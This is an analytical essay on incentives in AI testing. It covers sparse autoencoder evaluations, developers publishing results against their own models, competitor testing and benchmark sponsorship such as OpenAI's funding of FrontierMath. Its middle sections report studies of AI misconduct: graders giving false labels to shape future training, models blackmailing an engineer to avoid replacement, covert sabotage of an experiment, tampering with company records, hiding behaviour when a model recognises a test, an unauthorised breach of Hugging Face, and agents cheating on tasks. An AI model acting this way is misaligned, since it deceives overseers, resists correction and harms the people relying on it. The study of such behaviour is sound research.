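AxBench appeared 15 months after Anthropic's first major SAE results. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies, both from 2024, in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and called this number surprisingly low. If the incentive argument is right, the delay occurred because the people best placed to test SAEs were afraid of what they would find. The table below shows who ran the main tests.

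| Test | Published | Who built it | Builders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | January 2025 | Outsiders, led from Stanford | Had a competing method |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Student programme | Hoped SAEs would win; their mentor worked on SAEs |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Developer (Google DeepMind) | Had built and released the SAEs they tested |
| Karvonen and colleagues | March 2025 | Mixed team, including developers' staff | Several had worked on SAEs |
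| Korznikov and colleagues | February 2026 | Outsiders | Had proposed an SAE design, which they didn't include |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | February 2026 | Developer (Anthropic) and its fellows | Tested a method their company had pioneered |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May 2026 | Outsiders | Had a new way of labelling features |

The record on SAEs gives little support to the idea that researchers avoid tests for fear of a bad result. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a group of students who had hoped SAEs would work all published negative results on the method after working on it themselves. Only AxBench came from people with a clear interest in seeing SAEs lose. DeepMind's team posted its findings on the forum LessWrong, which featured the post partly because it reported negative results. Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, writes in *Methodological disaster zone* that interpretability researchers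 worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI do.

DeepMind and Anthropic, however, earn their money from Gemini and Claude, so they could drop SAEs without losing customers. The builder with the most to lose was a startup, and no startup appears in the table. This is what the incentive argument predicts, but one company and one search are very weak evidence for it.

The other explanation is that researchers had no right answers to score SAEs against, because they can't read a model's true concepts directly. Nearly every paper on SAEs mentions this problem, and it helps explain why researchers fell back on measuring how well SAEs rebuild activations. But the most damaging tests got around it. Probing uses datasets with known labels, AuditBench uses planted behaviours, and Casper had shown in 2023 that planted faults could be used to score interpretability methods. The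 lack of right answers therefore explains only part of the delay.

Limited access and high cost probably mattered more than fear. Until Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, outsiders had few good SAEs for a capable model, and training a large set was expensive. AxBench, the MATS study and DeepMind's test all used Gemma Scope and appeared within about seven months of its release. That is fast for academic research, and it suggests that publishing the thing to be tested can matter as much as funding the test.

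Researchers could also earn academic credit more easily with new SAE designs, because a slightly more accurate reconstruction of activations was publishable, while a comparison with logistic regression might leave them with nothing new to offer. That would make even a researcher who didn't fear the result slower to run the comparison.

The random controls are the clearest example. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single GPU, and their experiments on artificial data needed no access to anyone's model. A university group could have run much the same experiments in 2023, without a company's permission and without knowing the true concepts of any real model. So neither cost nor the lack of known concepts can explain why these controls arrived more than two years after SAEs became popular, and outsiders with no SAEs of their own had no embarrassment to fear from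 running them sooner.

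## When developers publish results against themselves

Google DeepMind and Anthropic risked few customers by reporting bad results for sparse autoencoders. Developers have also published some bad results about their main models, which are more likely to cost them money. Those results are the best evidence against the incentive argument.

Some of these results hurt less than they seem to. A developer loses little if its rivals did just as badly, or if it has already replaced the model that failed. It can also limit the damage by choosing when to publish. And if outsiders can't rerun the test, they have to trust the developer's account of how bad the result was.

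### Claude as a grader

The most damaging case is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), which tested whether an AI model would give another model a false grade to protect behaviour it approved of. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's behaviour, and the grades can determine what future models learn. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, and a third did the work on its fellowship programme.

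One test used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because it involved mass surveillance. The grader had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, so the right label was always "non-compliant". But the grader's prompt said that the developer would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

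Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the team changed the warning to say that the developer would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated use of the labels must have caused most of the errors. With the original warning, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%.

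Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank companies. They picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and they didn't search as hard for subjects that might sway other graders. These choices made the test harder for Anthropic's models than for its rivals', which is the opposite of what the incentive argument predicts. The team had also seen a Claude grader make this mistake before designing the experiment, so they had reason to expect an unflattering result.

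The result also counts against methods that Anthropic relies on. Constitutional AI, a training method it introduced in 2022, uses AI grading, and audits with Petri, its auditing tool, can use it too. When the team asked Petri's auditor to label the model at the end of an audit, with the same warning, the auditor was wrong in all ten runs on Opus 4.6, in seven of ten on Sonnet 4.6, and in none on GPT-5.4. Petri normally leaves labelling to a separate model, and for the study's other scenarios the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

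Anthropic published before it had a complete fix. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then failed to give a valid label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused. When the team kept the original definition and let graders decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

Rival models looked worse than Claude in two of the study's three other scenarios. In a simulated AI lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did this, though Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs. In a simulated fraud, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, compared with eight for Opus 4.6, the worst Claude model. The study as a whole is therefore embarrassing for several developers. The transcripts are public, but the team says someone still needs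 to turn the scenarios into fixed, shared tests that don't favour any developer.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 disclosed that, in a simulation, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* then put 16 models from several companies through similar scenarios. Each model managed a fictional company's email and learned from it that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers closed off gentler options, for example by implying that the rest of the board was unreachable.

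In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed most often, in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and a few models rarely or never did. Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat the experiment.

Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the original finding had attracted a lot of media attention and that the follow-up emphasised that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. The follow-up probably helped Anthropic, because it turned a story about Claude into one about AI in general. The system card is better evidence against the incentive argument, because it named only Claude and Anthropic published it while trying to sell the model.

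Anthropic has since reported large improvements on this test. But Lynch and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic itself published this evidence that the model's perfect score was partly due to recognising the test.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

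In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published the results together in August.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. In one test, users tried to talk a model into breaking its standing instructions, and the Claude models slightly outperformed o3, OpenAI's best performer. OpenAI's testers had found these prompts by attacking its own models, so the test was probably harder for them than for Claude. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They also refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.

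In Anthropic's half of the joint tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 was the most robust.

The timing was convenient for OpenAI. It had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and it said in its announcement that the new model was much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, three of the weaknesses under discussion. Outsiders could read sample conversations from the tests but could not rerun most of them.

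In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies were close to a second agreement to test each other's models. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

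Ehsan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles, distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers) and liability. Elon Musk has said that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. The deal's terms seem to address part of each problem. They banned keeping data, which makes distillation harder, and they covered only models already on sale, so a test couldn't produce a warning before release. A company that kept selling a model after a warning could still be liable, though. The deal's collapse fits the incentive argument but is weak evidence for it, because the reason is unknown.

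### GDPval and a rival in first place

OpenAI also built a capability benchmark on which Anthropic came first. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks involve producing real work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

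Graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, was more accurate, but Claude's documents looked better. The graders may sometimes have guessed which model they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its name.

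OpenAI released the 220 tasks and an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. Repeating the full test is much harder because, for each model, the team made nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and the average comparison took more than an hour.

GDPval shows that OpenAI will publish a ranking it doesn't win. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will build a test it expects to lose, because nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI expected to lose this one. The main finding, that AI models are approaching professional quality, also helps OpenAI sell its models.

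| Case | Did rivals do as badly? | When did it come out? | What did it count against? | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as a grader | No | After the models were in use | Recent models and AI grading | Partly |
| Claude 4 system card | Not tested | With the new model | A new flagship model | Later, with the follow-up's code |
| Blackmail study of 16 models | Many did | After the system card | Current models | Yes |
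| OpenAI and Anthropic's swap | On some tests | After GPT-5's launch | Older models, in OpenAI's case | Mostly not |
| GDPval | Anthropic did better | After GPT-5's launch | OpenAI's newest model | Yes, but expert grading is expensive |

The developers controlled the timing in every case, and they may have held back other results.

### Why a developer might publish anyway

A company that warns only about its rivals' models sounds as if it is trying to sell its own. If it also reports its own models' failures, governments have more reason to believe its warnings about others. A developer also gains less from hiding a failure if it expects a government tester to find it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has run its own alignment tests on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

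Developers also publish some results as practice for future rules. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk from Anthropic's deployed models to prepare for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic released the report with an outside review by the evaluator METR. The report rated the risk as very low, though not negligible, so it contained little that would embarrass the company.

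A popular test also brings its developer influence, which may be worth a poor first score. If other companies adopt Anthropic's blackmail scenarios or GDPval, the company that built the test has a head start on the problem.

Bad results can support a case for regulation too. Anthropic called for more transparency from leading developers in its blackmail study. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't withdraw or update them after release. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. A developer with this motive would want evidence that the danger is widespread, so it would prefer a study of 16 models to a report about its own models.

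Employees have interests of their own. A researcher who finds a striking failure in the company's model gets a well-known paper out of it, while someone in sales may lose a customer. Many safety researchers took the job because they worry about these failures, and they may leave if the company hides what they find. The Information describes OpenAI as rethinking its safety strategies partly because of employees' fears. The incentive argument assumes a developer has one set of interests, which is probably its biggest mistake about large companies. Such disagreements are less likely at a startup with ten employees and one product.

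### Are alarming results just advertising?

A cynic would say that companies publish frightening results because they make the models sound powerful, and there is some support for this. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it also argued that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Customers looking for a hacking tool could take the disclosure as a reason to choose OpenAI's models.

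But it was a damaging advertisement, since the attack led to the California lawsuit. OpenAI also couldn't easily have kept the attack secret once Hugging Face knew. By August, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so having one no longer set a developer apart.

The cynical reading doesn't fit several of the other results. A company gains no customers by showing that its grader gives false grades or that its chatbot refuses 70% of factual questions. GDPval gave a competitor good publicity. The blackmail study is a mixed case. Planning blackmail takes some skill, but a company choosing a model to run its email would hardly see this as a selling point.

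The cynical view is more useful for predicting which results developers won't publish. If advertising matters to them, they should be quicker to report that a model is dangerously good at something than that a safeguard fails unnoticed. The study of Claude as a grader is an exception, and a few more like it would make the cynical view hard to defend.

### Rivals as testers

A company may be willing to expose a competitor's failures even if it won't publish its own. In 2002, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reputedly after a competitor tipped them off, and Sony missed out on $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) uses this case to introduce a model of when firms test each other's products.

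In the model, each firm spends money to meet a product standard but can't be sure it has succeeded. It also decides how much to spend on testing each rival. If it finds a violation, it tells a regulator, which confirms the evidence and blocks the rival's product. The remaining firms can then charge more. The expected gain from a test is therefore:

(chance that the firm's own product stays on sale) × (chance that the rival's product breaks the standard) × (added chance of catching it) × (profit from the rival's absence)

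The last term is min(vᵢ, vⱼ)·qᵢ·qⱼ, where *v* is the quality of each firm's product and *q* is how much the firm makes. Removing a good rival is worth more than removing a bad one.

These figures are invented. A test costs $4 million and catches half the violations the regulator misses. The firm's own product has a 90% chance of staying on sale.

| Rival | Share of violations the regulator catches | Chance of a violation | Profit if the regulator blocks the rival | Expected gain from a test | Does the firm test? | Total share caught |
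|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0% | 20% | $100 million | $9.0 million | Yes | 50% |
| Weak | 0% | 80% | $10 million | $3.6 million | No | 0% |
| Strong | 50% | 20% | $100 million | $4.5 million | Yes | 75% |
| Strong | 60% | 20% | $100 million | $3.6 million | No | 60% |

The weak rival is four times as likely to break the standard, but nobody gains enough from its removal to pay for the test. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to comply.

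The last two rows show how a regulator's testing can crowd out testing by rivals. When the regulator raises its own detection rate from 50% to 60%, the rival firm stops testing and the total detection rate falls from 75% to 60%. This sudden drop depends on the test having a fixed cost. If firms can adjust their testing gradually, Plambeck and Taylor find that a small amount of regulator testing replaces an equivalent amount of rivals' testing, leaving the total unchanged. They add that testing by independent third parties has the same effect.

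Detection is highest with a moderate number of firms, because in a crowded market each one earns too little for compliance or testing to be worth much. With very few, the firms might agree not to check on each other. That is a concern in AI, where OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Cooperation could lead the firms to run more joint tests or to keep quiet about each other's failures. So far, Anthropic has continued to publish rivals' failures alongside its own.

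The model's central assumption mostly doesn't hold for these AI tests. A rival that catches Claude giving false grades can't report it to a regulator that will take Claude off the market. Plambeck and Taylor also consider a weaker penalty, in which the regulator only tells consumers about the violation. This is closer to what happens when a developer publishes a rival's bad score, but the score hurts the rival only if customers care about the failure and trust a competitor's evidence. The model also assumes that firms commit to a sales volume before any violation comes out. An AI developer can respond to bad publicity by cutting its price, which would reduce what its rivals gain from exposing it.

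There is little evidence yet that official testers are crowding out rivals in AI. AISI tests Anthropic's models, and one of its researchers helped write the study that tested models from six developers. OpenAI wrote that government evaluators could help by standardising the software for such tests, which would make it easier to test a rival. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. That might have made their deal with each other seem less necessary, but neither company has said so.

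The model's prediction about weak firms seems to fit AI better. Developers test the models of their best-known competitors and have little to gain from exposing flaws in a small startup's content filter. They also can't test a monitoring system that a rival uses only internally. Competition therefore does most to expose failures in well-known models that are sold publicly, and does much less to expose failures in the safety methods that already have the fewest tests.

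## When the company being tested pays for the benchmark

Hard tests are expensive, and the company with the most money to spend on one is often the company whose model is being tested. Anyone who designs, funds, runs or reports a test and has a stake in the result has a conflict of interest, including a company that pays for a test of its own model. This doesn't imply that the company has cheated.

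How much harm a conflict of interest can do depends on which of five powers the sponsor has. A sponsor that chooses the tasks can leave out the ones its model fails. One that owns the tasks can decide who else may use them, and one that sees them early can train or tune its model on them. A sponsor that controls publication can delay or block a bad score. One that can end the contract can pressure the evaluator without changing the test, because the evaluator needs the money.

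### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours to solve. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. It measures capability, not safety, but its sponsorship is unusually well documented.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders first, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

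The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could publicly name its funder. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that day that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that Epoch AI disclosed the connection in a one-sentence acknowledgement in its paper.

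More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many of them didn't know about the sponsor. The contract only partly explains this, since Epoch AI says it was always free to tell contributors that an AI company had sponsored the work. It says it should have done so more systematically.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained about the secrecy on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but the agreement was only verbal. AI researcher Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*.

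Besiroglu also pointed to a held-out set of 50 problems that would let Epoch AI check scores independently. But Epoch AI was still finalising the set in January, so it hadn't yet used it to check o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors, before they take part, who is funding a benchmark and who will see the data. It also promised to disclose this publicly.

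### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. Several differences between this test and the one in December could explain the different scores, though a reader who knew about the funding might suspect that OpenAI had cheated in December.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had a lot of computing power for each problem. BusinessGhana reports that the version OpenAI later released used less. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have run the model with better supporting software, and that OpenAI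 used an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

The change in problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's original 180 problems, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set. The model, the computing power or the software must have made a difference too.

The two organisations also got different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Gaps like these show how much a company can raise a score by running the test itself, even if it never sees the questions in advance. They are poor evidence that the company trained on the answers.

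### Did OpenAI benefit from seeing the problems?

A better way to look for cheating is to compare a model's scores on problems that OpenAI could see with its scores on problems that it couldn't, as Epoch AI has done for several later models. OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3, but lacks the solutions to 53 of them. It also commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, which has 48 private problems. OpenAI has 28 of these with their solutions, but doesn't have the other 20 or their solutions.

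| Model | Set | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its models should have done better on those problems, but they did worse on them in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro did do better on the Tiers 1–3 problems that OpenAI had solutions for, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of the model's gaps between the two sets of problems was statistically significant.

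This is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include o3, and it doesn't rule out a small advantage for the models it does include. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would need to be about 15 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so a real advantage of 5 or 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, but the held-out problems in Tier 4 may well be easier, which would hide some of the benefit of having seen the others.

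OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems. A company can run dozens of experimental versions of a model on a benchmark and keep the design choices that raise the score. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders can't check this.

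The evidence shows that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned it, could see most of the answers, and kept its role hidden from the public until the day it announced a record score. The claim that it used its access to raise that score is still only a suspicion.

The terms were very different when xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model in July 2025. xAI also provided computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and said it would publish the results whatever they were.

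| Power | OpenAI and FrontierMath | xAI and the Grok 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Partly: it commissioned advanced mathematics and provided expertise, but mathematicians wrote the problems | No |
| Owning the tasks | Yes | No |
| Seeing the tasks early | Yes, for most of them | No, though its servers received the questions during the test |
| Controlling publication | Over its own role until December 2024, but not over scores | No |
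| Ending the contract | Terms not stated, but it went on to commission more problems | Terms not stated |

Epoch AI published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4. The score was low partly because eight of the 48 problems ran into technical errors, which Epoch AI generally marked wrong. Still, the case shows that a company can pay for a test of its own model and have a poor result made public.

The last of OpenAI's powers in the table may matter most to a small evaluator. Epoch AI was free to publish a low score for o3, and it did so around the time it was working on further problems for OpenAI. An organisation less willing to upset a customer might have delayed publication.

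FrontierMath is now too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and that Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

Those results came after Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, having found errors in 42% of the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists these changes alongside a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. The errors could help test the old suspicion, because a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions should sometimes give an answer that Epoch AI has since found to be wrong.

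### Evaluators that sell to the companies they rank

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if nobody sponsors its benchmark. If it sells other services to the developers it ranks, it may worry that a bad score will drive a customer away.

Arena has this conflict on a large scale, because it sells its analysis to developers it also ranks. A developer that dislikes its rank could stop buying. Arena also has a strong reason to stay honest, because its data would be worth much less if people thought the ranking was for sale. Which matters more probably depends on how many customers it has. Losing one developer would take away 5% of an evaluator's revenue if it had 20 equal customers, but half if it had only two.

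Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, credit Arena with releasing its prompts, answers, votes and ranking rules. This makes it hard for Arena to secretly change a published score in a customer's favour. But Arena didn't release the scores of versions that developers tested and dropped, and readers can't tell from the votes and rules which of the ranked developers are paying customers.

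Scale AI's conflict is harder to detect. It sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on SEAL, its leaderboards with secret questions. A client's model might do well on SEAL without having seen the questions, because it was trained on similar tasks from Scale. Truong and colleagues warn about this overlap but don't measure how much it affects scores.

The startup Gray Swan launched a public safety tracker in December 2026. The tracker is meant to provide an independent alternative to developers' own tests, which produce most public safety data, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than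 Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Gray Swan's choice of a single scenario could therefore determine the order at the top, but it couldn't explain Gemini's score, which requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

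Gray Swan also sells tools for attacking and protecting AI systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests with one of them, Shade, so Gray Swan has some reason to please Anthropic. It also has a reason to make AI models in general look dangerous, because that helps it sell protection.

The ranking alone can't show whether either motive had an effect. OpenAI and Anthropic may have worked harder on the problem. OpenAI built its own test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That fits Gray Swan's result, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting good results.

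Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* states that the company's own researchers write the benchmarks, and that it publishes every result and the method behind it but keeps the test items private. Outsiders know who chose the tasks but can't judge whether the choice was fair. The main weapons tests cover 54 models, while the cheating test covers 20. This is probably because agent tests are slow and expensive, but an evaluator that chooses which models to test could also leave one out to protect a customer.

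### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, we would expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to.

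Some of this difference may be innocent, since a company that spends millions on a trial will usually pick a drug it thinks will work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, which is harder to explain by the choice of drug.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still get the answer it wants by choosing a question likely to produce that answer.

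The easiest way to do this is to choose a weak comparator, the treatment the new drug has to beat. A company can compare its drug with a placebo when a good treatment already exists, or give the rival drug at a poor dose, and every number in the published paper can still be accurate.

Trials of antipsychotic drugs are an example. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of head-to-head comparisons, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. In 90% of the sponsored studies, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The three results in the title form a circle, so they can't all be right. Heres and colleagues identified possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results.

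A sponsor can also set an easy target. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. If the old drug helps 60% of patients and the permitted margin is 10 percentage points, a drug that helps 55% can pass. Flacco and colleagues (2015) examined 319 head-to-head trials in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor*. Of the 57 company-funded trials that aimed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

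The same thing can happen with AI safety methods. Suppose a startup's lie detector catches 70% of lies, while an older detector catches 60% with its default settings but 75% when tuned for the same data. If the startup tunes only its own detector, it can truthfully report that its detector beat the older one, 70% to 60%. In their study of sparse autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this mistake by improving the ordinary probe too.

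But the medical figures don't carry over directly to AI. Early access to the test matters much more in AI than in medicine, because a company can train its model to do well on a test but can't do the same with a drug. Critics can also rerun many AI tests in a few days if the model and the tasks are public, while repeating a drug trial takes years and a great deal of money. The choice of what to compare against matters less for public rankings of models, which usually include the main rivals, than for papers about a new safety method, where the researchers make that choice themselves.

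It would also be hard to calculate a ratio like 1.27 for AI. Researchers would need many sponsored and independent tests of similar models or methods, and would need to know who paid for each. Medicine also has the advantage that companies register many trials in advance, so outsiders can see that a trial exists before they know its result.

### Secret questions and public methods

Epoch AI kept FrontierMath's problems secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but the secrecy also gave OpenAI an exclusive advantage. If Epoch AI had published everything, all developers would have had the same access, but the test would soon have become useless.

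As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

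One argument for keeping a benchmark's scoring weights secret comes from economics. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to make its model more honest or harder to jailbreak, and it knows that honesty makes up 90% of the score. It will probably spend almost all ten weeks on honesty. If it doesn't know the weights, a cautious developer will work on both. A 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer shows that hiding the weights can work better than any scheme that discloses them, if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about which task it finds easier.

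Test questions are harder to keep secret for AI than for the SAT. An evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can keep a copy. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, by running the model through another company, Fireworks. The connection was so unreliable that Epoch could test only a random sample of 100 problems. With a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose weights aren't public, an evaluator has to go through OpenAI or a host OpenAI chose, such as Amazon's cloud service.

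Secret questions also get less scrutiny. Epoch AI took 19 months to release corrections for the errors in 42% of FrontierMath. More openness might have helped, but one of the ten public sample problems also contained a mistake, which Epoch AI didn't fix until January 2026. Epoch AI had been marking several models wrong for giving the right answer to the question as written.

Secret test questions are a bigger problem when the results are unflattering. A developer with a bad score has an incentive to blame faulty questions, and outsiders can't check that claim if the questions are secret. Publishing old questions as new ones replace them would let outsiders check some of the evaluator's work. That wouldn't be safe for every test, since questions about biological weapons may be dangerous to publish even when they are old.

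The compromise also overlooks a problem that FrontierMath revealed, which is that a benchmark can have private content and a public design while one developer holds most of the answers. Truong and colleagues do say that benchmark builders should reveal who defines a test and how they choose its components. Builders should also reveal who paid for the test and who has seen the questions, because "private" means little if readers don't know who has access.

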